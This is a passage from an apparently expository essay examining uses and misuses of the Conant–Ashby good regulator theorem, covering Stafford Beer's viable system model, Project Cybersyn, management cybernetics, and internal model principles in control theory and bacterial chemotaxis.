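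*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the 1970 paper's abstract correctly, then quotes a later work that says the theorem covers "every effective regulator". The later work adds that being effective "does not require being optimal", which removes the theorem's main condition.

Some authors loosen the wording openly. *Connecting the Good Regulator Theorem with Semantics* offers "Every decent regulator of a system must include a model of that system" as an informal extension. That claim is still unsupported, but labeling it informal keeps readers from mistaking it for what Conant and Ashby proved. Ruffini gives "is (contains) a model" as an informal gloss and, in the same table, describes the theorem's notion of a model as weak.

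These signs are reasons to read further, but a paper can show all of them in one sentence and still use the theorem properly. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) first says that effective controllers must "internally model their environment", a claim that would get a poor grade on its own. The next line includes both "optimal" and "simple" when stating the theorem. The paper then notes that agents with memory and partial information violate the theorem's assumptions, and it turns to Virgo and colleagues' theorem instead, so its argument doesn't depend on the first claim.

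## Stafford Beer and management cybernetics

Stafford Beer (1926–2002) was a British consultant who applied cybernetics to companies and governments. He counted Ashby as a friend and built his theory of organisation on Ashby's work, starting from the law of requisite variety, which is older than the 1970 theorem. Judging by two of his main reference lists, Beer's theory does not depend on the theorem, though later writers in this tradition treat the theorem as a law of management. Beer had also published his own account of models five years before Conant and Ashby published theirs.

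### The viable system model

Beer wanted to know what any organism or organisation needs to survive as a separate entity. In *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989), a retrospective first published in 1984, he traced the question to a year he spent as an army psychologist from 1947. He ran a unit of 180 illiterate soldiers, all of whom a psychiatrist had classed as psychopathic personalities. They kept their own violent form of discipline, and visitors found the unit as a whole extraordinary. Beer began to suspect that individuals and groups follow some of the same rules. He pursued the idea in the steel industry during the 1950s and eventually arrived at five functions he thought necessary and sufficient for survival. The table shows them for an imaginary company that owns several bakeries.

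| Function | What it does | In the bakery company |
|---|---|---|
| System One | Does the basic work, in units that largely manage themselves | The bakeries and their managers |
| System Two | Stops the units from disturbing one another | A shared schedule for flour and delivery vans |
| System Three | Runs the whole from day to day, allocates resources and audits the units | Operations managers at head office |
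| System Four | Looks outward and ahead | People who study rivals, new ovens and changing diets |
| System Five | Decides what the organisation is for and balances Three against Four | The board |

System Two is the least obvious of these. Beer explained it in *Brain of the Firm* (1972, enlarged 1981) with a company in which one division supplies several others. When something goes wrong in the supplying division, its managers may be too proud or too hopeful to say so. The other divisions hear a vague rumour and build up stocks in case deliveries stop. The finance department objects to the cost, the divisions invent informal rules to protect themselves, and the whole company starts to oscillate. System Two automatically sends the change in the supplying division's output to all the others as a number, so they can revise their plans at once.

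Systems Three and Four both serve the whole organisation, but Three manages its current internal operations, while Four deals with its surroundings and future. Beer compared an organisation without a working System Four to a cat that has lost its higher brain and can kick when prodded but cannot plan.

The model is also recursive. In Beer's words, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". Each bakery needs its own five functions, and so does the company, which belongs to an industry and a country. A manager who understands the diagram for one level can therefore use it for the next.

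Recursion complicates any use of the 1970 theorem, because the same person can be a regulator at one level and part of the regulated system at another. For example, a bakery manager regulates the bakery, while head office regulates the manager. Beer also conceded that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary, and that he might have counted a different number of functions if he had divided them differently. Anyone who claims that "the firm" must have a model therefore has to specify who regulates what.

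### The model in System Four

Beer's theory comes closest to the theorem's title in its claim that System Four "must contain a model" of the corporation. He argued that without one, senior managers would have no idea what sort of firm they were running. He allowed that the model might be scattered around the firm in pieces, and that perhaps nobody there thought of it as a model. This makes the claim true almost by definition, since any idea that managers have of their firm counts as a model.

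Beer wanted firms to have better models, and one example in his book is a simulation based on the work of his colleague R. H. Anderton. It is a working model in the full sense because its parts reproduce how the firm changes. Managers can divide investment among better products, new products and cheaper operation, and two further settings represent how quickly the market responds and how much the firm can borrow. Earnings feed back into later investment, so managers can run the simulation forward to see a plan's effects over several years. Anderton concluded from such experiments that two of a firm's main control loops, one for earnings and one for matching products to demand, make each other less stable.

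Beer proposed to put System Four in a control room, an idea he took from the war rooms of the Second World War. One wall would show the current state of the firm, another its past and a third its possible futures. Managers would try out decisions there before making them, and he banned paper from the room.

### The law of requisite variety

Beer held that Ashby's law stands to management as Newton's laws stand to physics. Variety is the number of different states that something can take. In Ashby's scheme, a disturbance and a regulator's action together determine an outcome, and the law limits how far the regulator can reduce the variety of the outcomes. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the regulator does the same thing, then

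number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of actions.

Suppose a disturbance leaves a dial at one of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and the regulator can then turn it clockwise by zero, two or four places. The regulator can bring every even position to 0 and every odd position to 1, but with six disturbances and only three actions, at least two outcomes must remain. If the six positions are equally likely, the lowest possible outcome entropy is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3, which is one bit. A regulator that can turn the dial any number of places can always bring it to 0, which lowers the entropy to zero.

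The law of requisite variety concerns whether a regulator has enough actions, while the 1970 theorem concerns how the best regulator uses the actions it has. A regulator that can turn the dial by any number of places but picks the number at random has enough variety, yet does no better than one that never touches the dial. The theorem, for its part, does not show that three actions are too few. The simplest optimal regulator with three actions is still a function of the dial's position, and so a "model" in Conant and Ashby's sense, even though one bit of uncertainty remains.

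The two results combine in one case. To bring the dial to 0 every time, the regulator must turn it by a different amount from each position, because the same turn from two different positions would leave the dial in two different places. The function from states to actions is therefore one-to-one. The same argument works whenever different states lead to different outcomes under the same action and the regulator achieves a single outcome. The best regulator then matches its system in the one-to-one sense that Conant and Ashby's abstract suggests. The argument doesn't apply to the fixed putter, because the sloping ground gives the same outcome wherever the hole is.

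Beer applied the law to management. Customers and competitors can do far more than a firm can, and the firm's operations can do more than its managers can follow. Managers therefore have to reduce the variety that reaches them, for instance by looking only at exceptions, or increase the variety of their own responses, for instance by letting staff make more decisions themselves.

Beer and Ashby disagreed about how widely the law applied. According to Beer, Ashby thought that it mainly concerned the capacity of information channels, and sometimes said that he had only generalised a theorem of Claude Shannon's. Beer answered with an example from Ashby's own profession. Psychiatrists have a great many names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so however well they transmit a diagnosis, they cannot respond to each illness differently.

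Some readers objected that the law is a tautology, and Beer replied that all mathematics is "either tautologous or wrong". His reply defends the law but not every use of it. In the same paper he asserted that monetary controls lack the variety to regulate an economy and that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime. He may have been right, but he did not count the disturbances or the responses, or show that different disturbances would lead to different outcomes if the response stayed the same.

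### What Beer meant by a model

Beer's retrospective takes its account of models from a lecture of his that *Nature* printed in 1965. In that account, a modeller knows about some of the events in a real system and gives each of them a counterpart in a scientific description. The counterparts make up the model. The assignment f has to preserve the relations among the events, which for addition means that

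f(a₁ + a₂) = f(a₁) + f(a₂).

Beer used the example of a factory with three shifts. If the shifts make 40, 50 and 30 tonnes and each tonne costs £10, an accountant can add up the tonnes and then find the cost, or find the cost of each shift and add those up, and get £1,200 either way. But the accountant cannot work back from £1,200 to what each shift made. Beer considered this kind of loss acceptable if the modeller chose it deliberately and remembered it. He worried more about events the modeller had never noticed, because a model can fit everything known about a system and still leave out what matters most.

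This is a stricter idea of a model than the one in the 1970 theorem, where the mapping from states to actions doesn't have to preserve any relations among the states. Beer was also describing representations that people build and use to make predictions, whereas the theorem is only about behaviour.

Beer also cautioned that any system can be mapped onto any other under some transformation. Ashby used to say that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for someone interested only in the fact that the brain takes up space and lasts through time. A claim that one thing is a model of another, including the claim in the title of the 1970 paper, therefore has almost no content until someone specifies which features correspond.

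### What Beer cited

The reference lists in the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* include two of Ashby's books but not the 1970 paper. Beer warned that his bibliography was selective, but he described one part of it as the full references for works mentioned in the text. The paper's absence from that part is therefore better evidence than its absence from a list of further reading would be. The retrospective's reference list also omits the paper, although Beer discussed Ashby at length in the retrospective and used the scheme of Sommerhoff's that Conant and Ashby had adapted for their example of a hunter and a pheasant.

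Neither list shows what Beer cited in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) or *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985), the other two books in which he set out the viable system model, so he may have used the theorem there. The lists do show that he could present the viable system model at length, including the requirement that System Four contain a model, without citing the theorem.

There is one possible allusion to the good regulator theorem near the end of *Brain of the Firm*, where Beer described a general method for changing organisations and added that "by cybernetic theorem" the method must generate a model of its own activity. He did not say which theorem he meant, and he may have been thinking of his own principle of recursion. If he meant Conant and Ashby's theorem, it doesn't support his claim, because it doesn't cover a system's model of itself.

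The 1970 paper would not support Beer's statement about System Four either. The statement says "contain", whereas the theorem says a regulator must be a model, and System Four's model has to cover the whole corporation, including System Four. Beer's own argument, that managers need some idea of the firm they manage, is more persuasive than the theorem would be.

### Models in Project Cybersyn

The largest application of Beer's ideas was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government had nationalised much of industry. Fernando Flores, who led a group of officials working on the new state sector, invited Beer to help manage it. Beer arrived on 4 November 1971 and had an agreed plan eight days later. He estimated that governments in advanced countries saw a full picture of their economies about nine months late, and he proposed to collect figures from Chilean factories every day. The country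 could not afford much new equipment, so the plan relied on telex machines and two computers in Santiago.

Project Cybersyn had four main parts:

- Cybernet, a telex network that connected factories with the computers and with one another.
- Cyberstride, a set of programs that searched the factories' daily figures for early signs of change.
- Checo, a simulation of the Chilean economy.
- An operations room based on the one in *Brain of the Firm*.

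Beer's teams also made a flow chart of each factory, with boxes and lines sized to match the amounts of material, and used it to choose what to measure. Ten or a dozen figures were enough for most plants, including stocks of raw material, likely bottlenecks and absenteeism, which Beer used as a rough sign of morale. The programs turned each figure into three ratios. If a plant makes 60 tonnes, could make 80 with its present resources and could make 100 after improvements, its productivity is 60/80 or 0.75, its latency is 80/100 or 0.8, and its overall performance is their product, 0.6.

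The project used different kinds of model. The flow charts showed what was connected to what, but nobody could use them to simulate what would happen next. Cyberstride used a new statistical method to judge whether an unusual figure was a passing error, a sudden jump or a change of trend, and to forecast later figures. It modeled how a series of numbers behaves, without representing the production processes behind them, such as how a factory makes cement. Only Checo was meant to reproduce how the economy worked. By September 1972 it had parts for national income, inflation and foreign exchange, and the team was using it to run simulations years ahead.

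Beer reported that nobody was eager to rely on Checo's results. The team saw itself as still learning the trade, and Beer thought the main problem was the national statistics, which were out of date by differing amounts. He had planned to update the simulation every day with figures from the factories, but this never happened.

The project's biggest test came in October 1972, when owners of lorries and shops went on strike and tried to paralyse the country's distribution. The operations room was not ready. Flores set up an emergency centre beside the telex room, with eight sections for transport, food and other needs, and similar centres in the regions. The network soon carried 2,000 messages a day. Two senior members of Beer's group set up a filter to separate messages that needed an instant decision from those that only added to the general picture. The government survived, and one senior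 minister said it would have collapsed on the night of 17 October without the cybernetic tools.

Beer attributed this to fast communication, quick decisions and good use of the few transport facilities the government still controlled. He also thought it important that many people in the network could act, so that not all decisions had to come from the centre. Later in the book he considered whether the computers and the futuristic room had been mere frills, since "the basic success was due more to organizing structural variety than to anything else". He took this argument seriously but did not accept its conclusion, because he thought governments could not react fast enough without technology.

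Checo, the part of Cybersyn that best fits the phrase "working model", thus had no role in the success that Beer valued most. The emergency centre did have information about the state of the roads and stocks, so a claim about its internal state would be reasonable. But the network coped with a crisis in distribution even though Beer's map of the economy was faulty at the time. He concluded after the strike that the map had mixed up two levels of recursion and treated distribution as a link between industry and the public, when distribution had become a system with its own management.

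None of this confirms or refutes the theorem, because nobody knows the lowest outcome entropy the government could have reached, and the people in the emergency centre had only partial information. The evidence for Cybersyn's success is also thin, since it comes largely from Beer, who designed it, and there was no comparable strike without the network. A military coup overthrew Allende in September 1973, before anyone could test the full system.

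### From theorem to law of management

Barry Clemson, an American follower of Beer's, included the theorem in an introductory book on management cybernetics in 1984. *What is Management Cybernetics?* (Clemson, 2011) reprints the book's list of 22 laws, principles and theorems, which Clemson and Allenna Leonard compiled in 1982 or 1983. Number 17 is the law of requisite variety, and number 18 is the "Conant-Ashby theorem", whose entry consists only of the title of the 1970 paper.

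Whether the title is right again depends on what "model" means. Clemson's list doesn't define the word, so a manager will almost certainly take it to mean something that can be used to make predictions, and the entry is unsupported in that sense. Clemson also recommends that readers replace "system" in each law with the name of their own organisation. For the bakery company, number 18 then becomes the claim that every good regulator of the company must be a model of the company. Nobody has checked whether the company's managers see its full state or get the best possible results, so this claim is not a finding about the company, although it looks like one.

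The second entry on the list, the "Darkness Principle", is that no system can be known completely. If that is true of firms, no manager sees the whole state of a firm, and the published theorem doesn't apply to managers unless one narrows the system to the features they can observe.

Markus Schwaninger and his colleagues at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland made the theorem the foundation of a research programme called model-based management. In the foreword to *Modellbasiertes Management*, a German-language volume of conference papers, Grösser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2014) quote the title of Conant and Ashby's paper and restate it to mean that the effectiveness of a management process cannot be better than the model it rests on. They call this law universally valid because people always base decisions on models, whether they know it or not. They conclude that models are an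 important condition for an organisation's survival, perhaps the most important, and that pursuing good ones is imperative.

The restatement differs from the claim they quote. Conant and Ashby didn't rank models by quality or relate a model's quality to the quality of results. If the model is the regulator's mapping from states to actions, as in the theorem, the restatement is trivial because the model's results are simply the results of that mapping. If the model is a representation in a manager's head or computer, as Grösser and colleagues define it, the restatement needs some measure of how good a representation is.

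The three-state example shows why this is difficult. The states s1, s2 and s3 have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Action a works in s1, action b works in s2 and either works in s3. Suppose one manager can recognise only s2 and another can recognise only s3. Each gets 0.81 bits of information about the system. The first manager always succeeds by choosing b in s2 and a otherwise. The second cannot tell s1 from s2, and does best by choosing a in both, which succeeds three quarters of the time overall. A third manager who recognises nothing can do just as well by always choosing a.

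A more informative model also does not guarantee better results. In the last section, the error-free controller that reversed every action had more information than the noisy one that acted correctly, but did worse. Managers with a poor model can also succeed by luck. The St. Gallen claim, as worded, is therefore unsupported.

Managers who cannot tell two situations apart cannot reliably respond to them differently, which limits the average results they can achieve. More information never lowers that limit, because managers can ignore what is not useful. Grösser and colleagues may have had this weaker claim in mind, since they argue that a model determines which facts people consciously notice. But the elementary argument above about information supports the claim, and the 1970 theorem adds nothing to it.

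Their argument for universal validity also proves less than they want. If every decision rests on a model, firms that fail have models too, so having a model can't explain survival. Only the quality of the model could, and the theorem doesn't address quality. The meaning of "model" also shifts. The foreword covers both mental models, which include assumptions, norms and views of the world, and formal ones such as simulations. In the next chapter, Schwaninger and Grösser define model-based management as the leadership of organisations with the support of formal models. Even if everybody has a mental model, it doesn't follow that a firm needs a simulation.

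In the same chapter, Schwaninger and Grösser complain that people often transfer cybernetic concepts illegitimately between technology, biology and society. The foreword's use of the theorem is a good example, because it extends a proof about a regulator with a known set of states and actions to managers in general, without any check that the proof's conditions hold.

### The 2016 survey

Most of the evidence for the viable system model comes from case studies, many of them by people who wanted to show that it was useful. In *A Test of the Viable System Model*, Schwaninger and Scheef (2016) knew of no published case in which an application had failed. They tried to refute the model using a larger sample, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper.

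Schwaninger and Scheef gave a questionnaire to people at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, most of them senior managers. They collected 349 completed questionnaires and could use 261, of which 80 came from firms with fewer than 50 people. Forty items measured how well developed each of the five functions was. The survey had no direct measure of viability, so they used the firm's culture instead. Respondents placed their firm on scales between opposites such as open and closed, modest and arrogant, or long-term and short-term, and one end of each scale was treated as a sign of viability.

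Firms with stronger Systems One, Two, Four and Five had better culture scores. The regression coefficients were 0.154, 0.206, 0.131 and 0.238, all significant at the one percent level. System Three's coefficient was −0.059 overall and −0.190 among small firms, where it was significant at the five percent level. The five functions, together with firm age and size, accounted for about 49 percent of the variation in culture scores. Firms with more strong functions also scored higher, but how uneven the functions were made no difference. Schwaninger and Scheef also tried three measures of financial performance, with inconclusive results.

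Schwaninger and Scheef overstate their result when they conclude that the survey "strongly corroborates" Beer's model. Beer claimed that all five functions are necessary, and the hypothesis about System Three failed. They suggest that firms now carry out this function through teams and networks that the questionnaire did not capture. They may be right, but a test designed to refute a theory is much weaker if the researchers can explain away a failed prediction afterwards.

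The same person also rated both the functions and the culture of each firm, as Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge, so managers who were pleased with their firms may have rated everything highly. Some questions overlap too. A firm that regularly examines its future will score well on System Four, and its managers will probably also call it long-term oriented.

A further problem is that all the firms were still in business. The researchers count 212 organisations with no strong functions and only four with as many as four strong functions, though their tally adds up to 353, more than the number of questionnaires they collected. If weak functions are enough for survival, the claim that all five are necessary is hard to test, and if weak functions are not enough, it is unclear how so many of these firms survived. A better test would follow firms over time and compare those that closed with those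 that did not.

Schwaninger and Scheef's survey doesn't test the 1970 theorem, which they don't cite. They didn't measure how predictable the firms' outcomes were, compare the firms with the best possible regulator or examine whether managers took the same action whenever the firm was in the same state. A positive result for Beer's System Four would show that looking ahead goes with a healthier culture, not that good regulation requires a model. The seven questions about System Four cover whether the firm watches outside developments, reviews its strategy and encourages unusual ideas, but not whether it has a model.

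## Systems biology: adaptation in cells

Biologists who study how cells adapt often write that a cell contains an internal model. They usually cite the internal model principle, a family of results in control theory that Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham began in the mid-1970s, rather than the 1970 good regulator theorem that the St. Gallen writers recommended to managers. In this work, adaptation means specifically that a cell responds to a change around it and then returns to its earlier level of activity, although the change persists. Xiao and Doyle equate perfect adaptation with what engineers call constant disturbance rejection, so biologists can apply theorems from control engineering directly.

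In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call the title of the 1970 paper a "classic slogan" and trace the internal models in research on bacteria and homeostasis to the internal model principle of control theory. Unlike the 1970 theorem, that principle requires something inside the regulator, though it can be as small as one stored number.

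### A controller with one stored number

Suppose that the level y of some substance in a cell follows

dy/dt = −y + u + d.

Here u is the rate at which a controller supplies the substance, d is a disturbance that adds to the supply, and −y is the rate at which the substance breaks down. The target is y = 3. Since y settles at u + d, the controller has to supply 3 when there is no disturbance.

An integral controller keeps changing the supply for as long as there is an error:

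du/dt = −k(y − 3), with k above zero.

When d steps from 0 to 2, y rises above 3 and u starts to fall. Both stop changing only when y is back at exactly 3, and by then u has fallen from 3 to 1. This happens for any positive k, even though the controller never receives d.

A proportional controller sets the supply directly from the current error, for example u = −9(y − 3). With no disturbance, y settles at 2.7, because the controller supplies 2.7 only when y is 0.3 below 3. After the step, y settles at 2.9. A gain larger than 9 brings both values closer to 3, but no finite gain makes y independent of the disturbance.

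The integral controller does better because u can stay at 1 when the error is zero. With no error, its equation becomes du/dt = 0, which is also the equation of a constant disturbance. An integrator "models" constant disturbances in the sense that it can produce any constant signal when the error is zero.

The controller does not model the rest of the system. If the substance starts to break down twice as fast, so that dy/dt = −2y + u + d, the controller still brings y back to 3, now with u = 4 when d = 2. At the original breakdown rate, u would also be 4 if d were −1. Working out d from u therefore requires knowing the breakdown rate, and the controller holds no separate record of either.

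The model also covers only constant disturbances. If d grows steadily by 0.5 per unit of time and k is 1, y settles at 3.5. Cancelling a steady rise takes a second integrator, and cancelling a sine wave takes an oscillator of the same frequency.

### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham's best-known theorem, published in 1976, applies to linear systems with a plant (the thing under control) and a controller. It covers controllers that remove the effect of every disturbance in some class, even when the plant's parameters change slightly. Francis and Wonham proved that such a controller must use feedback from the regulated variable, and that the feedback path must include a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances.

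Wonham (2018) divides the principle into two claims. The first is that perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model. The second is that perfect regulation that persists despite small changes in the controlled system requires both error feedback and an internal model.

The second claim needs its condition. A controller that measures d directly and supplies u = 3 − d holds y at 3 with no integrator or memory. But if the breakdown rate doubles, y falls to 1.5 and stays there, because the controller does not measure y.

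Conant and Ashby preferred this second kind of controller because it acts on the cause of the error. It also fits their theorem, because each value of d goes with exactly one action. The integral controller does not fit as it stands, because its action is not a function of the disturbance. Just after the step, when d is 2, u is still about 3, but later u is 1 while d is still 2. Conant and Ashby objected that error control must always leave some error. This is true while the integral controller is adjusting, but if the disturbance is constant, the error then disappears.

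The two results are easy to confuse because both conclude that a regulator needs a "model", and Wonham, like Conant and Ashby, writes of "good" regulation when asking what is necessary for it. Baltieri and colleagues write that the internal model principle "in some sense formalises" the claims of the 1970 paper. This is a little generous, since the principle concerns a model of whatever produces the disturbances, whereas the title of the 1970 paper refers to a model of the system being regulated. Ruffini avoids the confusion by setting the results side by side in a table, with different objects and sources for each.

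### Sontag's version for adaptation

Francis and Wonham's conditions are hard for biologists to apply because a cell has no ready-made division into plant and controller, and biologists can't easily check whether it would still adapt if its parts were connected differently. In 2003, Sontag proved a theorem that requires neither the division nor the robustness in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*.

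Another condition has to replace them, because a system whose output is always zero adapts perfectly to every input but contains no model of anything. Such a system is the control-theory counterpart of the putter fixed at 63 degrees. Sontag's condition is signal detection, which means that the output must reflect sudden changes in the input. More exactly, there is a number r such that, in every state of the system, the input directly affects the r-th time derivative of the output but no lower derivative.

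The theorem also requires some technical conditions that linear systems meet automatically. The inputs must come from a source that keeps returning close to any state it has been in, as the sources of constants and sine waves do. If such a system adapts to every input in the class, one can rewrite its equations as two linked blocks. One block receives only the output, and when the output is at its target, that block can generate every input in the class.

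The rewriting can produce an internal model where nobody would look for one. Suppose that the controller that measures d is slow, so that

du/dt = (3 − d) − u.

When d steps from 0 to 2, y jumps above 3 and comes back as u falls to 1. The controller has no feedback from y at all. But adding the two equations gives

d(y + u)/dt = −(y − 3),

so the sum y + u is an integrator of the error, and Sontag's theorem counts it as the internal model. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* makes the general point: *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) states the principle as the claim that one should be able to recast any system that adapts to steps as one that integrates an adaptation error.

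Biologists find both arrangements in cells. According to *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms*, almost all adaptation mechanisms in microbes involve either feedback or feedforward, which is control based on the input rather than the output. A proof that a cell "contains an internal model" doesn't show which of the two it uses, or that any one molecule does the integrating.

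The table compares the three theorems.

| | Conant and Ashby | Francis and Wonham | Sontag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Lowest outcome entropy | Error goes to zero for every disturbance in a class | Output returns to its target for every input in a class |
| Main extra condition | No needless randomness | Still works after small changes in the plant | Output reflects sudden changes in the input |
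| Object of the model | The system's state | The source of the disturbances | The source of the inputs |
| Conclusion | Action is a function of the state | Controller contains a generator of the disturbances | Some part of the rewritten system can generate the inputs |

### How *E. coli* adapts

The standard example of cellular adaptation is the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It swims straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new random direction. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that the bacterium is too small to compare the concentration of food at two points on its body. It therefore compares concentrations over time and tumbles less often while they are rising, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

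If an experimenter suddenly adds an attractant everywhere, the bacteria almost stop tumbling. Over the next few minutes they return to their earlier tumbling rate, though the attractant is still there. This adaptation keeps high concentrations from saturating the bacterium's sensors, so it can still detect further changes and follow gradients over five orders of magnitude of background concentration.

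The bacterium adapts at receptors on its surface, which trigger tumbling when active. Attractant makes them less active. The enzyme CheR makes them more active by attaching small chemical tags (methyl groups), and the enzyme CheB removes the tags. For the bacterium to adapt exactly, the number of tags has to rise by just enough to offset the attractant's effect.

In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a mechanism that needs no fine-tuning. If CheR works at a constant rate V, and CheB removes tags only from active receptors, then the total number of tags m follows

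dm/dt = V − B(A),

where A is the receptors' activity and B(A) is CheB's rate of removal, which rises with A. The number of tags can stop changing only when B(A) equals V, which fixes A at one value. The concentration of attractant does not appear in that condition. The equation has the same form as the integral controller's, with tags in place of u and activity in place of y.

Uri Alon and colleagues, including Barkai and Leibler, tested the idea in 1999 by changing the amounts of these proteins in living cells. They tracked the cells by video before and after adding the attractant aspartate. They measured precision as the steady tumbling rate without attractant divided by the rate after adaptation, so a precision of 1 means exact adaptation.

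When they varied CheR from 0.4 to 6 times its normal amount, the time to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the steady tumbling rate roughly tripled. But the cells still returned to their own earlier rate within experimental error. Changes to CheB had a similar result:

| Cells | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
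| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheB without its control region | 0.74 | 9 | 0.90 ± 0.13 |

Active receptors also switch on CheB through its control region, and many researchers had thought that this loop made adaptation exact. The last row rules out that explanation, because cells without the loop still adapted.

In the worked example's terms, the experimenters changed both the target and the speed of the controller, and y still returned to whatever the target was, as it should under integral control. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that integral control is built into Barkai and Leibler's model, and argued that some form of it is necessary for any cell that adapts perfectly and robustly.

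Sontag used a related model of the same bacterium as an example. Its integrator is the concentration of receptors with attractant bound plus the concentration of receptors without. He noted that applying his theorem to this model is pointless, because anyone who has the equations can find the integrator directly. The theorem is more useful earlier, when biologists know that a cell adapts and want to rule out candidate mechanisms that have no integrator.

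### What the bacterium's model covers

Once a bacterium has adapted, the number of tags on its receptors depends on the concentration of attractant. An experimenter who counted the tags could estimate the concentration, so the internal-state reading is correct here. The working-model reading is correct only in a very weak sense, because the tags could be used to predict only that the concentration will stay the same.

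The bacterium finds food because this prediction fails. As it swims up a gradient, the concentration keeps rising and the tags lag behind, as the integral controller did behind a steadily growing disturbance. The lag keeps the receptors less active than normal, so the bacterium tumbles less and keeps going. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* adds that the response is proportional to the relative size of the gradient, so a rise from 10 to 11 has about the same effect as a rise from 1 to 1.1.

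For this reason, the 1970 theorem would be the wrong one to cite even if the bacterium met the theorem's other conditions. If the outcome is the tumbling rate, outcome entropy is lowest when the rate never changes. A mutant with receptors that don't work would keep the rate perfectly constant but never find food. Sontag points out that engineering and biology generally differ in this way. A driver would rather not notice a bump in the road at all, but a cell often has to detect a change before it returns to normal.

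### Exact and nearly exact adaptation

Alon and colleagues' error margins were mostly around ten percent, so their data cannot distinguish exact from nearly exact adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell. This is a problem for any argument from the internal model principle, which in its original form assumes that the error goes to zero.

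In 2008, Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias partly solved this in *An approximate internal model principle*. They proved that a system that detects its inputs and adapts to within a small error contains an approximate model of the inputs, with an error of the same order. Their example was again chemotaxis. The usual model assumes that CheB works equally fast on receptors with and without attractant. If the two speeds differ slightly, adaptation is slightly imperfect, and the system contains something close to an integrator.

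The theorem covers only families of systems whose equations change smoothly as the error shrinks to zero. This excludes proportional control, where the gain would have to grow without limit. A proportional controller with a high enough gain can get arbitrarily close to the target without storing anything.

So a small final error is not enough to show that a cell has even an approximate integrator. Suppose that the integrator in the worked example leaks, so that

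du/dt = −k(y − 3) − lu.

If k is nine times l, y settles at 2.7 before the step and 2.9 after it, the same values as under the proportional controller. But with a slow integrator, y first rises well past 2.9 and then comes back, whereas under proportional control it rises smoothly to 2.9. The bacteria's sharp response and slow recovery are therefore better evidence of an integrator than the small final error is.

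### Integrators by design

Researchers have also built integral controllers into cells. In 2019 Stephanie Aoki, Mustafa Khammash and colleagues engineered one in *E. coli*, using a design called antithetic control, in which two kinds of molecule disable each other. If z₁ and z₂ are their amounts and x is the quantity to be controlled, then

dz₁/dt = μ − ηz₁z₂ and dz₂/dt = θx − ηz₁z₂.

Subtracting one from the other removes the term they share:

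d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx.

The difference between the two amounts acts as an integrator, so if the system settles, x must equal μ/θ. For instance, with μ = 6 and θ = 2, x returns to 3 no matter how fast the molecules disable each other. In growing cells, x returns only approximately to μ/θ because growth dilutes both molecules, which makes the integrator leak.

*Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022) reports that Ankit Gupta and Khammash later proved that if two reaction rates define the target, every reaction network with robust perfect adaptation includes integral action. One kind of molecule can provide this action when the chemistry is deterministic. When random fluctuations matter, as they do in cells with few copies of a molecule, the network must include an antithetic pair.

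This result is much closer than the 1970 theorem to what biologists want when they write that a cell "must" contain something. For a defined class of networks, it derives a requirement on their parts from behaviour that an experimenter can measure.

*Regulation without calibration* (2025) examines the limits of the principle. It calls integral control the clearest success of regulation theory. An integrator needs little calibration because every constant signal obeys the same equation, but an oscillator must match the frequency of the sine wave it cancels. A controller could correct a mismatch by adjusting its own model, but the paper argues from the history of adaptive control that such adjustment reduces robustness. It treats this trade-off as an open question for engineers and neuroscientists.

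Baltieri and colleagues proved that one can always interpret an internal model in the engineers' sense as a set of beliefs about which states of its environment are possible. However, no observation ever changes these beliefs, because the principle describes a controller that has already succeeded, so its error signal is always zero and gives no new information. For the integrator, the belief would amount to "the disturbance is 2 and will stay 2".

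### Microbes that anticipate

Some microbes come nearer to having a predictive model, because they respond to one signal in a way that prepares them for another. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, the temperature around it rises and then the oxygen level falls. In 2008 Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie found that the bacterium's genes respond to a rise in temperature much as they do to a fall in oxygen. When they grew the bacteria in conditions where the two changes no longer followed their natural pattern, the link between the responses quickly weakened.

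Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported a similar case in 2009. In the gut, *E. coli* usually encounters lactose before maltose. Lactose switches on some of the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose doesn't switch on the genes for lactose. Bacteria repeatedly exposed to lactose alone lost this early response to it. The researchers also found that yeast coped better with a stress after experiencing the one that usually precedes it.

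The one-way link is important evidence because if the cell simply controlled both sets of genes together, one would expect each sugar to switch on both. The loss of the response in the laboratory also suggests that the natural order of events had maintained it.

These cells therefore contain information about upcoming conditions as well as present ones. The link from lactose to the maltose genes is still a small model. It represents one regularity, cannot be used to predict what follows an unfamiliar sequence of sugars, and changed only over generations. The evidence comes entirely from experiments. The 1970 theorem could not replace them, because a cell that detects only the first sugar does not have access to the state it is preparing for, and no one has shown that its response is the best possible.

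A model of the surroundings is also different from a model of oneself. *Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology* describes a controller that acts in advance on a model's predictions, and explains that a model that is never updated drifts from reality until the whole system fails. The laboratory bacteria had such an outdated model when their surroundings changed. The paper then calls cells excellent examples of systems with "internal models of themselves", but the experiments on anticipation do not support that, because they show links between outside events.

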